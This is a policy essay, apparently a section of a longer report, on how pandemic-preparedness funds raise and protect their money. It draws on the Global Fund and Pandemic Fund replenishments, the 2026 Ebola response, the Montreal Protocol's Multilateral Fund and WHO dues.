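*Austerity Reduces Public Health Investment* (Jacques and Noël, 2022) found that neither a government's chance of re-election nor its position on the left or right made a difference to public spending on disease prevention in 25 OECD countries between 1970 and 2018. Disease prevention is a wider category than pandemic preparedness and includes screening and vaccination. If elections drove underspending, prevention budgets should have been tightest when a government feared losing one.

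Austerity did reduce spending on prevention relative to treatment. A spending cut worth 1 percent of GDP immediately lowered the ratio by 0.1 percentage points, from an average of about 7.7 percent. That effect is small, but austerity was the only factor with a statistically significant effect in every version of Jacques and Noël's model. They think prevention gets too little attention for any party to win votes with it. On that view, governments always neglect prevention, and budget cuts make the neglect worse. A fund would then be most useful in a recession, regardless of when the next election fell.

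The years after COVID-19 fit this description. Prevention rose to 6 percent of health spending in OECD countries during the pandemic and was back at 3 percent by 2023, according to the OECD's *Health at a Glance 2025* (2025). Some fall was expected because governments no longer had to test and vaccinate whole populations, but the share returned to its old level, which suggests that countries chose to add nothing permanent. Foreign aid also surged. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* describes funding for the COVID-19 response as the largest increase in health aid on record, after decades in which donors gave very little for preparedness.

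Political parties had also lost interest in pandemic preparedness by 2024. Wenham and Potluru (2025), in *Analysing the engagement with pandemic preparedness, prevention and response*, read 43 manifestos from that year's elections. Thirty-three did not mention the subject, six mentioned it briefly and only four made specific commitments. Several parties described COVID-19 as a rare event, and India's Bharatiya Janata Party called it a "once-in-a-century event". The sample is uneven because it covers only English documents, and 13 of the 43 came from Namibia. Some of the 29 parties that promised to expand health care would also have improved preparedness without mentioning it. Still, *Pandemic amnesia* describes the same silence in Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, two years after Indonesia committed to setting up what became the Pandemic Fund.

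None of this proves that politics caused the cuts. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* notes that some places had built up their capacity before COVID-19 and then reduced it. Changing political priorities could explain this, but so could a reluctance to pay for staff and equipment that stand idle for years, which an unelected hospital manager might share.

Elected governments do sometimes invest for the long term. *Governing for the long term* (Jacobs, 2011) examines pension policy in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany and identifies three conditions for such investment. A government must be able to survive the electoral risk, have a believable forecast of the benefits, and have the institutional capacity to pass the policy despite organised interests that would rather shift the costs onto others. Canada met these conditions in 1998, when it raised pension contributions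 early to avoid larger increases later.

Defence is a still larger exception. Radin and Eleftheriades point out that the world spent almost $2 trillion on it in 2020. Much of that goes to preparing for wars that may never happen, and parliaments approve it year after year. Soldiers, suppliers and whole towns would notice a cut to defence, while disease surveillance has few such defenders. A purpose with enough people behind it can evidently survive the yearly vote.

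### Four problems with one name

Writers use "short-termism" for at least four different problems. A separate fund helps with some much more than others.

| Problem | What it means | What a separate fund can do |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | People value a benefit less because it comes later | Settle the decision once, so that nobody reopens it every year |
| Uncertainty | People doubt that the measure will work | Pay for research and trials, though the source of revenue makes no difference |
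| Distrust | People doubt that politicians will keep their promises | Tie the money to its purpose by law and publish the accounts |
| Benefits abroad | Much of the gain goes to people in other countries | Get other countries to share the cost |

People are impatient for the benefits of policies, but less so than is often assumed. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of life-saving policies that differed in cost, the number of lives they would save and how long they would take to work. The oldest participants were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that would take 50 years to work than one that would take 10. But the number of lives mattered more than the delay, and people generally preferred a large benefit later to a small one sooner. They were not especially averse to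 policies that would save lives only after their own deaths.

Personal patience is also a poor predictor of support for complicated policies. In *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, it predicted support for a delayed local investment, but not for more complex policies aimed at the future.

Uncertainty and distrust seem to matter more. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes an experiment in which Americans considered a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent a crisis in Social Security, the public pension system. Some read that the crisis was five years away and others that it was 40 years away. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among those who read that it was five years away.

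To find the reason, Jacobs and Matthews assured people that the reform was simple bookkeeping and easy to carry out. The gap shrank significantly, which suggests that people had been unsure it would work. Only people with little trust in government to keep its word cared much whether the benefit came in five years or 40. They found little sign that people opposed the later benefit because they put little value on the future.

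This is the best evidence in favour of a fund, because a fund's design can address distrust. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the law placed the revenue in a trust fund for that purpose. But they were also much more willing to pay a higher fuel tax for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the work. A global board is further from voters than Congress is, which could offset some of the trust gained from a legal earmark. The experiments did not include an international body, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

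Uncertainty is a harder problem for AI safety research than for disease surveillance. Health agencies have long experience of what laboratories can detect, but nobody can yet say with much confidence which research projects will prevent an AI disaster. Guaranteed funding would not resolve that uncertainty, and it could even protect a weak project from justified criticism.

The fourth problem is that voters may prefer to spend money at home, even when a laboratory abroad might prevent an outbreak next month. The experiments on Social Security, governors and disaster spending all concerned domestic policy, so their encouraging results may not apply here. Radin and Eleftheriades would take preparedness out of aid budgets and present it as protection for the countries that pay, which is accurate and might help. A fund can also assure each contributor that others are paying. But voters who simply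 want less money to go abroad will also want to give less to the fund.

### Who can stop the money, how fast and at what cost

The third premise depends on what happens if nobody acts. A grant from a yearly budget ends unless parliament approves it again, while a levy written into permanent law continues until somebody repeals it. To use invented figures, suppose the grant has a 90 percent chance of approval each year and the levy has a 2 percent chance of repeal. Because the yearly risks add up, the grant has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years without a break, while the levy has an 82 percent chance.

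No revenue is beyond politics altogether, so a label such as "independent" or "automatic" reveals little. Three questions give a better idea of how secure a source is:

- Who can stop the money?
- How fast can they do it?
- What would it cost them?

A single finance ministry can propose to end an ordinary grant to an international fund, the next budget can carry out the decision, and the government loses almost nothing. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters who do not reward preparedness are unlikely to punish a government for cutting it. Most of the people who lose protection may also live in other countries and have no vote in the donor country.

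A levy should do better on the first two questions. Parliament would normally have to change the law to end it, which takes longer than leaving a line out of a budget and gives defenders time to organise. A levy may do less well on the third question, because repeal pleases the people who pay it and so might win the government support.

Diversion is probably a greater danger than repeal, since it lets the government keep the income. Jacobs and Matthews describe the fear that money collected for Social Security today "might get spent on fighter jets tomorrow". Ministers can hold back a levy during a crisis if it goes through the national treasury. If the company that collects the levy pays the fund directly, diverting the money requires a more visible step, and perhaps a new law. Either arrangement can only make the decision slower and more embarrassing for a parliament that is determined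 to take the money, not prevent it.

Even money that stays within its official purpose can fail to reach its intended use. Jacques and Noël found that health systems financed from general taxes spent more on prevention than those financed from separate insurance contributions, although this result came mainly from Australia, Canada, Ireland and Italy. There was good reason to expect the insurance systems to protect prevention better, because contributions tend to rise with costs, sometimes automatically, and are harder for finance ministers to cut.

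This is likely because insurance contributions are reserved for health care as a whole, so prevention still has to compete with hospitals and doctors for money. A global fund that paid for both preparedness and emergency response could have the same problem, because an outbreak in progress will always seem more urgent than a laboratory for the next one. Its rules would need to protect the fund's total income and also reserve a share of it for preparedness.

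Permanent revenue can also shrink without any political decision. A carbon levy is meant to reduce emissions, but as they fall it raises less money for whatever it finances. A charge on air tickets would have failed when the money was most needed, in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. A yearly budget at least allows a government to spend more when the need grows. A fund can hold a reserve or draw on several sources whose income does not fall together, but a government short of cash may be tempted to take the reserve.

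Pooling money across countries helps keep a fund's income steady, with or without levies. If ten equal contributors each have an independent 10 percent chance of missing a payment in a given year, the fund will often lose one share, but the chance of losing four or more at once is only about 1 percent. This works only if no contributor is much larger than the rest, which was not true of the Pandemic Fund when the United States accounted for two-thirds of its pledges. The contributors' troubles must also be unrelated, and a worldwide recession would hit all ten together.

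### Unelected governments and persuadable voters

Governments that face no elections also neglect preparedness. The Chinese authorities, who faced no vote, hid the SARS outbreak. An unelected leader may still put the present first for fear of a coup, a rival or a bad year for the economy. The argument could therefore refer to any leader's expected time in office instead of elections. There is little evidence on how much elections themselves contribute to this neglect, because Healy and Malhotra studied one democracy and Jacques and Noël compared OECD members with each other. A levy may also be less secure under a ruler who alone can cancel it by decree.

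The more serious challenge is that voters may be open to persuasion. If Gilens and colleagues are right, politicians could win support for preparedness by telling people about it, reducing the need to keep the money away from the yearly vote. This approach might also be more democratic. Referendums on flood protection have already worked this way in several American states, although those voters were protecting their own homes.

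Persuasion and a separate fund can work together. Jacobs and Matthews (2017) argue in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make its promises believable, so a well-designed fund could help win voters over. But the two conflict over publicity. A levy that few people notice may provoke little opposition, but few people will defend it when a finance minister needs the money. Publishing what the levy pays for gives its opponents something to attack, but it is also the most practical way to improve the answer to the third question, because ministers then have to explain to voters which laboratory or vaccine programme they intend to close.

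## Funds that governments refill every few years

Most large international health funds raise their money through replenishments, in which governments promise money from their national budgets, usually for about three years at a time. This arrangement falls between a yearly grant and a permanent levy. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has held eight such rounds. It is only partly a preparedness fund, since it spends most of its money on three existing diseases. Its fundraising is still a good test of the method because the Pandemic Fund and other health funds ask many of the same governments for money in much the same way.

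### From a target to a grant

The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026), a paper for its February board meeting, describes most of the eighth round, which had five steps:

1. Investment case: in February 2025 the fund's secretariat asked for $18 billion and listed what the money would achieve. According to Aidspan, which monitors the fund, it promised to save 23 million lives and reduce the death rate from the three diseases by 64 percent.
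2. Campaign: over the next nine months, donors announced early pledges at conferences in Seville, New York and Berlin.
3. Summit: South Africa and the United Kingdom hosted a pledging summit in Johannesburg on 21 November 2025, just before the G20 leaders met. The total reached $11.34 billion.
4. Conversion: each donor signs a contribution agreement, usually with payments over several years, and then pays. By the end of March 2026, 37 percent of donors had signed and 8 percent of the money had arrived.
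5. Allocation: the board decides how much to divide among countries, long before most of the cash is in. In February 2026 it approved $10.78 billion for country grants and $260 million for "catalytic investments", which help countries adopt new drugs and tests.

National politics can change the result at every step. The secretariat has to choose a target before it knows how much several dozen governments are willing to pay. Aid from OECD donor countries fell by 23.1 percent between 2024 and 2025. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026), prepared for the July board meeting, acknowledges that outside shocks had challenged the assumptions behind the fund's investment case.

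During the campaign, elections and changes of leadership delayed some pledges because new administrations wanted to reconsider them. The fund had prepared for this by having two host countries, which made the campaign less dependent on either one's political calendar, and by letting governments announce pledges whenever their budgets allowed. However, early pledges can reduce the pressure on other donors, and the secretariat concluded that a rolling campaign works only if it has a clear end date.

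Donors must then fund their pledges in later budgets, so the fund's staff follow budget debates in donor countries. Some donors do not make multi-year pledges. Sweden pledged 683 million kronor for 2026 alone, and the Global Fund (2026) announced in June that Sweden had added another 70 million. Swedish ministers still decide the contribution each year, as they would for an ordinary grant.

Governments also disagree about the allocation. Citing well-placed sources, Djoko Kamgain reports in *Global Fund Board’s 54th Meeting* that the United States did not support the decision on catalytic investments. Grants can shrink even after the board has approved them. GFAN (2025), a network that campaigns for the fund, recorded that the board discussed in May 2025 how to reduce grants mid-term. At the same meeting, members warned that programmes would be at risk if donors did not pay what they still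 owed.

### Why the eighth round fell short

The eighth round secured $12.64 billion, $5.36 billion below the target. The change from the previous round is a better measure of donors' decisions than the shortfall, because a target is only a request. The seventh round raised $15.67 billion from 50 public and 27 private donors, according to the Global Fund's *Seventh Replenishment Lessons Learned and Action Plan toward the Eighth Replenishment* (2023). The total fell by about $3 billion, and cuts by the United States and France account for roughly four-fifths of the drop.

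The American pledge fell from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, which Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* attributes mainly to the "America First" strategy. Many people in global health had feared a larger cut because, as Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* explains, the United States had dismantled its foreign aid system that year. The reduced pledge still accounts for more than a third of the round.

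France, traditionally the second-largest donor, had increased its contribution by about a fifth in each of the two previous rounds. It then cut its contribution by 58 percent, from €1.6 billion to roughly €670 million, although the pledge was not final when Health Policy Watch reported it. The foreign ministry said the government had to keep the 2026 deficit to 5 percent of GDP. Health Policy Watch attributes the budget pressure to President Macron's loss of his parliamentary majority, after which the government had to use a special constitutional procedure to pass the 2026 budget without a normal vote.

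The two explanations are compatible. The French cut looks like the effect of austerity that Jacques and Noël described, and a government without a majority also struggles to protect a programme whose beneficiaries live abroad.

The European Commission missed the summit for a procedural reason. The EU sets its budget seven years at a time, and governments had not yet adopted the one for 2028 to 2034. The Commission said it could not legally make a pledge that ran across both that budget and the current one, which ends in 2027. It worked out a promise of €700 million over four years but was not ready to announce it at the February board meeting either. By the end of March the fund had included the €700 million in its total of $12.65 billion. Because the money covers four years instead of three, it amounts to about 26.5 percent less per year than the previous pledge. A seven-year budget makes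 spending more predictable while it lasts, but the change from one budget to the next delayed this pledge.

Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact* compares seven early donors and finds that Denmark and Spain increased their pledges; Switzerland, Australia and Norway maintained theirs; and Germany and the United Kingdom reduced theirs. South Africa more than doubled its pledge, to $26.6 million. African countries that receive grants from the fund promised a combined $51.59 million, a small part of the total but a real cost to their own health budgets.

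Private donors pledged a record $1.34 billion to the Global Fund, slightly less than the American cut alone. The Gates Foundation promised $912 million of this, so their pledges do little to reduce the fund's dependence on a few large donors. The fund acknowledges that donors earmarked much of the private money, so the board can't freely use that part to fill the gaps that governments leave.

The shortfall will affect patients later. The fund plans to end support for 61 disease programmes in 35 countries in its 2027 to 2029 grants and leave them to domestic budgets, according to *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The plan is partly a response to lost money, but some recipient governments also want more control over their health systems. Dybul, who takes over as executive director in early 2027, thinks countries have only 12 to 18 months to prepare.

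### How much of the money arrives

Payment records show how well the money is protected between funding rounds. The fund compares each round with earlier rounds at the same stage of the cycle.

| Round | Share of pledges paid early in the cycle | Share paid shortly after the cycle ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | — | 95% |
| Sixth | 5% | 92% |
| Seventh | 7% | 86% |
| Eighth | 8% | Cycle ends in 2028 |

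Most of the pledged money arrives, even if it is late. By September 2024 donors had paid all their sixth-round pledges, according to the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the 8th Replenishment Action Plan* (2024). The seventh round has been slower. By the end of March 2026, three months after the cycle ended, 12 percent of donors had not signed an agreement.

The percentages also make the seventh round look better than it does when compared with the announced total. The fund had received $11.9 billion and compares this with "adjusted" pledges, which must total about $13.8 billion if the payments are 86 percent of them. The payments are 76 percent of the announced $15.67 billion. A country that planned its clinics around the announced total would have expected much more money than the fund had received.

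### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund has a shorter record and a weaker donor base. It began in 2022, during Indonesia's presidency of the G20, with $1.4 billion in pledges. Campaigners wanted $10.5 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. The initial fundraising eventually reached $2 billion from 27 contributors, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Investment Case 2025-2027* (2024).

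In 2024 the fund asked for another $2 billion. In Devex's *Pandemic Fund eyes $2B funding target to kick-start new strategic plan*, Priya Basu, who headed the fund's secretariat, described the money as a bridge "until we get on to a more sustainable financing pathway". She evidently did not see repeated appeals to donors as a permanent solution.

Donors had pledged $982 million by the end of October 2024, just under half the target, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. The United States had promised $667 million, and the fate of that money remains uncertain. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security*, a governing board statement from March 2026, gives totals for grants and co-financing but not for pledges, and does not mention the American promise. By then the board had approved $1.4 billion in grants, which the original $2 billion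 could cover. Later rounds will depend much more on whether donors pay the second set of pledges.

The board has awarded the $1.4 billion in three rounds, to 67 projects in 128 countries. The Pandemic Fund reports that applicants asked for more than six times what was available. It also claims that each dollar draws in seven more from other sources. The grants average less than $500 million a year, about a twentieth of the $10 billion a year that the G20's panel wanted in 2021 for a new fund.

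Only 91 of the 128 countries that benefit have national or cross-border projects of their own, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). The other 37 benefit only through regional bodies. The third round, in February 2026, gave $499.6 million to 20 projects. Mexico, Türkiye, Somalia and Malawi each received about $25 million, although their health systems differ greatly. If surveillance is mostly a weakest-link good, nearly equal grants are hard to justify. Outbreaks can start in middle-income countries too, but those countries have more money of their own to prevent them. The board has since adopted a tool to direct grants towards the countries most at risk, and it designed the fourth round, which opened in April 2026, as a pilot for those countries.

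The Pandemic Fund reports that its first two rounds have paid for 353 new or upgraded laboratories, 271 new surveillance systems, and training for 2,402 field epidemiologists and almost 90,000 community health workers, who learned to recognise the early signs of an outbreak. These totals show what the projects delivered, but not whether the results will last. For example, a new laboratory could lack staff five years after it opens.

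A better measure is the 7-1-7 target, under which a country detects an outbreak within seven days, reports it within one day and completes the first response within another seven. The Pandemic Fund reports that the share of supported countries meeting the target rose from 14 to 52 percent. This is a large and important improvement, but it would be stronger evidence of the fund's effect if the fund had compared these countries with similar ones that received no grant, since many governments were improving their surveillance after COVID-19 anyway.

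### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The Pandemic Fund faced a harder test in May 2026, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. The Bundibugyo virus caused the outbreak, and no approved vaccine or treatment for it existed. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 17 May, and by 29 May the fund's board had made available up to $220.6 million.

The board could act this quickly because of its experience with mpox, a viral disease that spread across several African countries in 2024. The Pandemic Fund (2024) fast-tracked $128.89 million for ten countries during that outbreak, and the board later based standing emergency procedures on the experience.

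The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) explains that four-fifths of the Ebola money, $175.7 million, would come from existing grants that nine countries could redirect from projects already under way. The remaining $44.9 million was for projects in Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo that the board would approve faster than usual. Countries had to request the money, so the $220.6 million total was a ceiling, and they may have spent less.

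Letting a country use its laboratory grant for tests during an Ebola outbreak made sense, and some of what it bought would remain useful afterwards. But paying for the emergency also used money meant for long-term work, which is the danger for any fund that covers both emergencies and preparedness. The fund had no separate reserve large enough to pay for the response, and unless donors replace the redirected money, some planned preparedness work will not happen.

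The clearest example of earlier preparation that helped in the outbreak came from a development bank. According to the World Bank's *Ebola Response* (2026), one of its regional projects had helped set up the main testing laboratory in eastern DRC and had paid to renovate the emergency centre in Kinshasa that coordinated the response. The Bank also made $243 million available for the outbreak, slightly more than the Pandemic Fund's ceiling. This is the Bank's account of its own work, not an independent assessment, but it does show that a country can build useful defences without a separate global fund. There is no comparable account of what the Pandemic Fund's grants achieved during the outbreak.

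Other donors were slow to pay, and by mid-June less than 10 percent of the money pledged for the Ebola response had arrived, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). Pledges grew quickly once foreign ministers took up the outbreak. After a meeting in New York on 23 September, they stood at about $2.9 billion in cash and goods, including $886 million from the United States, according to *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026) by Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. The agency urged donors to pay quickly.

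These figures are an example of how governments favour response over preparedness. In about four months, donors committed twice as much to a single outbreak as the Pandemic Fund had awarded worldwide in three years. The United States alone committed more to the outbreak than the $667 million it had promised the fund. The outbreak was still severe in November, when the World Health Organization approved trials of two candidate vaccines (Fletcher, 2026, *WHO Greenlights Two Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Vaccine Candidates For Phase 2/3 Trials*).

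### Gavi and CEPI

Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, and CEPI, the vaccine research coalition, raise money in the same way. At a summit in Brussels in June 2025, donors pledged more than $9 billion to Gavi for 2026 to 2030, against a target of $11.9 billion. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the summit that the United States would give no more until Gavi changed its approach to vaccine safety. At its own summit in March 2022, CEPI raised about $1.5 billion of the $3.5 billion it wanted. It is now collecting pledges for its next strategy, and in September 2026 the United Kingdom offered up to £100 million.

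| Fund | Date of total | Target | Pledged | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI | March 2022 | $3.5 billion | About $1.5 billion | About 43% |
| Pandemic Fund | October 2024 | $2 billion | $982 million | 49% |
| Global Fund | March 2026 | $18 billion | $12.65 billion | 70% |
| Gavi | June 2025 | $11.9 billion | More than $9 billion | At least 76% |

The two funds that mainly provide drugs, mosquito nets and vaccines came much closer to their targets than the two that mainly prepare for future outbreaks. This resembles the preference for direct payments that Healy and Malhotra found among American voters. Four funds are too few to establish a rule, and CEPI and the Pandemic Fund may have set more ambitious targets for their size. They are also younger and have had less time to build support in donor countries.

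Gavi's response to Ebola shows the value of having cash ready. Gavi committed $50 million from its First Response Fund, including $40 million to help manufacturers expand production before anyone knew whether their vaccines would work. A government could do this alone, but it would take on a large risk, probably after weeks of debate. Donors to a pooled fund have already shared the risk and agreed on who decides.

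### How well a replenishment protects the money

Any donor can stop contributing, and the others cannot prevent it. Whether this endangers the fund depends on how much the donor gives. If Denmark left the Global Fund, the others could cover its share, but they could hardly replace a country that provides more than a third of the money. The Pandemic Fund was even more exposed in 2024 because it relied on the American pledge.

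A replenishment makes it harder for governments to cut funding between rounds, because a new finance minister would have to break a signed multi-year agreement to do so. The Global Fund's payment records suggest that most donors keep these agreements. But the protection lasts only until the next round. France, after steady increases, cut its contribution by 58 percent in a single round.

A hypothetical yearly grant with a 90 percent chance of approval each time has a 39 percent chance of lasting nine years without a break. If the government decides only once every three years, with the same chance of approval, that rises to 73 percent because there are three decisions instead of nine. But each refusal now means three years without money, so interruptions are fewer but longer, and the fund receives the same amount on average. This arrangement suits a vaccine trial that needs three years of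 steady funding. It is less helpful for a surveillance network that has to run indefinitely, because a three-year gap could force it to dismiss most of its staff.

A summit should make it more embarrassing to cut a contribution, since leaders announce their pledges in front of each other. Donors can avoid this by pledging later. At Johannesburg, France and the European Commission both postponed their announcements, and both then offered less per year than before. A generous donor can also gain influence. South Korea maintained its contribution and now qualifies to join a voting group on the Global Fund's board. Even so, a government that cuts its pledge probably risks little with its own voters.

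Replenishments also require many countries to decide what to give within the same few months. The pressure to match others can raise the total, but if a round falls in a bad year for aid, most donors are short of money at once. Gavi and the Global Fund held their summits within five months of each other in 2025, and the Global Fund's finance committee has warned of donor fatigue and overlapping rounds. If a third of the donors renewed their pledges each year, one bad year would do less damage, although donors would feel less pressure to give without a large summit.

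The method raises large sums quickly and without a treaty. The Global Fund received $11.34 billion in pledges within about nine months of publishing its investment case, and the final total comes to more than $4 billion a year. Stone's proposed charges on carbon, dumping and fish would have raised less than half as much, even on his own estimates. The Pandemic Fund had its first $1.4 billion just over a year after the two panels called for a new fund. Governments can also give more when the need grows, which a levy does not easily allow.

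Regular fundraising also forces a fund to explain what it has done. Every three years the Global Fund has to defend its results to donors who could spend the money elsewhere. A central part of its case is its estimate of lives saved since 2002, now 72 million (Global Fund, 2026). A fund with guaranteed income could keep paying for a failing programme without persuading anyone. But scrutiny by donors favours results that are easy to count. The Global Fund can point to patients who received treatment, while a preparedness fund has to ask for credit for outbreaks that did not happen. A fund for AI safety research would have the same difficulty, and probably a worse one, because its donors would have no past disasters to compare its results with.

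## Treaty assessments, binding pledges and catastrophe bonds

In a replenishment each government names its own figure, so France could more than halve its contribution to the Global Fund without breaking any agreement. Governments have also tried to commit money more firmly, by writing each member's share into a treaty, signing a contract to pay for twenty years, or paying investors in advance to take on the cost of a disaster.

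### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It gave developing countries extra time to comply. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover those countries' extra costs, and required richer members to pay for it through assessed contributions.

Each country's share comes from the scale the United Nations uses for its own dues, with two changes. The Ozone Secretariat's *Multilateral Fund for the financial mechanism* gives the first scale, for 1991 to 1993, which caps the largest share at 25 percent and sets developing countries' shares to zero. Brazil, for example, owed nothing instead of the 1.45 percent it would have owed on the UN scale. The remaining countries' shares rise to make up the difference.

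By 2018 the cap was 22 percent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Contributions by parties to the tenth replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* lists Andorra at 0.006 percent on the UN scale and 0.0091 percent after the adjustment. The parties had agreed on $500 million in new money over three years, or about $167 million a year. Andorra therefore owed $15,167 a year, while a country at the cap would have owed $36.7 million.

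The Fund pays only the extra cost of complying. Its current rules, detailed in a report by the Multilateral Fund (2025), concern HFCs, coolants that do not harm the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. A large factory that makes household air conditioners can normally claim up to $13.60 for each kilogram of HFCs it stops using, or up to $680,000 if it used 50 tonnes a year. The money can cover new equipment, patents and, for a limited period, higher running costs. A chemical producer that closes a plant can claim lost profits and compensation for its workers.

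Companies can't get conversion funding for factory capacity they added after 1 January 2020 (2024 in some countries), which stops them from building plants in order to be paid to convert them. Countries that use only small amounts receive a fixed grant of at least $135,000 and must promise a 10 percent cut without asking for more money.

Many factories replaced the original ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs, sometimes with the Fund's help. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to reduce HFCs as well, so a factory that made the first switch can now claim the cost of a second. This is fair to the factory, but the Fund must now pay to remove some substitutes that it previously funded.

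### Payments and results

Many contributors paid late in the early years. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Note on the status of the Multilateral Fund*, 22 percent of the contributions for 1991 to 1996 were outstanding when the parties reviewed the accounts. More than half of the missing money was for 1996, and most of that was expected soon. But the Fund expected to receive only $1.4 million of the $64.7 million that members still owed for 1991 to 1995.

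The long-run record is much better. By May 2025 the Fund had received $5.06 billion, against pledges of $5.14 billion for 1991 to 2025. The comparison is rough because the amount received includes interest and the pledges include money due later in 2025. Even so, few international funds have a similar record over more than thirty years.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that its projects have eliminated about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. Developing countries have phased out CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, and several others. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040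 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Fund also claims to have prevented greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of 7 cents a tonne. This figure is too low. It appears to come from dividing the Fund's spending by all 51.1 billion tonnes that developing countries avoided emitting between 1995 and 2021, and they would have avoided some of those emissions without grants. If the Fund caused only a tenth of the reduction, the cost would be 70 cents a tonne, which is still very cheap.

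### A fixed share of a negotiated total

The treaty scale settles how countries divide the bill, but the parties still negotiate the size of the bill every three years.

| Period | Total budget | New contributions | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | $540 million | $500 million | $40 million |
| 2021–2023 | $540 million | $475 million | $65 million |
| 2024–2026 | Just under $1 billion | — | — |
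| 2027–2029 | $695 million | $360 million | $335 million |

COVID-19 delayed the 2021–2023 agreement until July 2022, halfway through the period it covered, as IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) explains. The latest negotiation, for 2027 to 2029, was harder. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but in November 2026 the parties agreed on little more than half of the lower figure. New contributions will be 28 percent below those for 2018 to 2020, before adjusting for inflation.

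Donors had an argument for paying less. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded what countries needed, and that New Zealand complained that overestimates led to large sums being carried over. The Fund's accounts support this argument. In May 2025 the Fund had $594 million unallocated. It had approved about $153 million at its two most recent meetings, which normally cover a year's business. At that rate, $695 million would last four and a half years.

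The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same balance (EIA, 2025). It called the underspending "missed opportunities" and wanted the Fund to approve more ambitious projects. Both sides have a point. The panel's estimates assumed that 19 countries would ratify the Kigali agreement, which the panel acknowledged was optimistic. But developing countries also have to finish phasing out HCFCs, an earlier generation of coolants, by 2030, and a slow year of approvals is a poor guide to what that will cost. Contributors will notice if an assessed fund collects money faster than it finds good uses for it, as this one evidently has.

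### Few producers, cheap substitutes and trade penalties

The Multilateral Fund is the most successful fund of its kind, but it faced an unusually manageable problem because production was concentrated. By the fund's own figures, Asia and the Pacific account for 90 percent of the chemical production that its projects have eliminated, and Africa for none. Closing a limited number of plants therefore achieved a great deal, and inspectors knew which sites to check.

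Reasonably priced substitutes were also available, and some CFC manufacturers expected to profit from selling them. The United States estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to Americans even if other countries did nothing, so, as with smallpox, at least one rich country had reason to act alone.

The treaty also penalizes countries outside the agreement by banning members from trading the controlled chemicals with them, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Members can lose trading rights too. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first time they had used this measure.

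Even so, the timing of accession suggests that the Fund mattered. China and India stayed outside the treaty until the parties agreed to create the Fund, and joined soon afterwards. Both had large populations that were about to buy refrigerators. The trade ban penalized countries that stayed out, while the Fund reduced the cost of joining, and neither seems likely to have worked as well alone.

Cheating is possible even under these conditions, though measurements of the air can at least show when emissions exceed what countries report. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The atmosphere now also contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product, than countries' reports can explain.

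Pandemic preparedness has few of these advantages. Every country needs disease surveillance, there is no substitute product to sell, and trade penalties tend to fall on the wrong country, because a government that reports an outbreak often faces travel and trade restrictions while one that conceals it avoids them for a time. AI is closer to the ozone case in that a few companies build the most advanced systems, but nobody can offer them a cheap and safe replacement that does the same job.

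### WHO's dues and the American withdrawal

The World Health Organization (WHO) also charges assessed contributions, which are annual dues based mainly on the size of each country's economy. WHO's *Assessed contributions* reports that 196 members and associate members owe these dues, which have provided less than 20 percent of the organization's budget for several years. Most of the rest is voluntary, and donors often decide what it is used for.

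In 2022 member states agreed to raise dues in stages to cover half of the core budget by about 2030. They approved a 20 percent increase in 2023 and another in 2025. Together these raise dues by 44 percent, well short of the 150 percent increase that both pandemic finance panels wanted.

The United States, which had owed 22 percent of all dues, gave notice in January 2025 that it would withdraw from WHO and left a year later. Unless other members take over its share, WHO's income from dues will be only about 12 percent higher than before the two increases. The United States also left owing roughly $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. Congress made paying the year's dues a condition of leaving when it approved membership in 1948, but WHO cannot enforce an American law.

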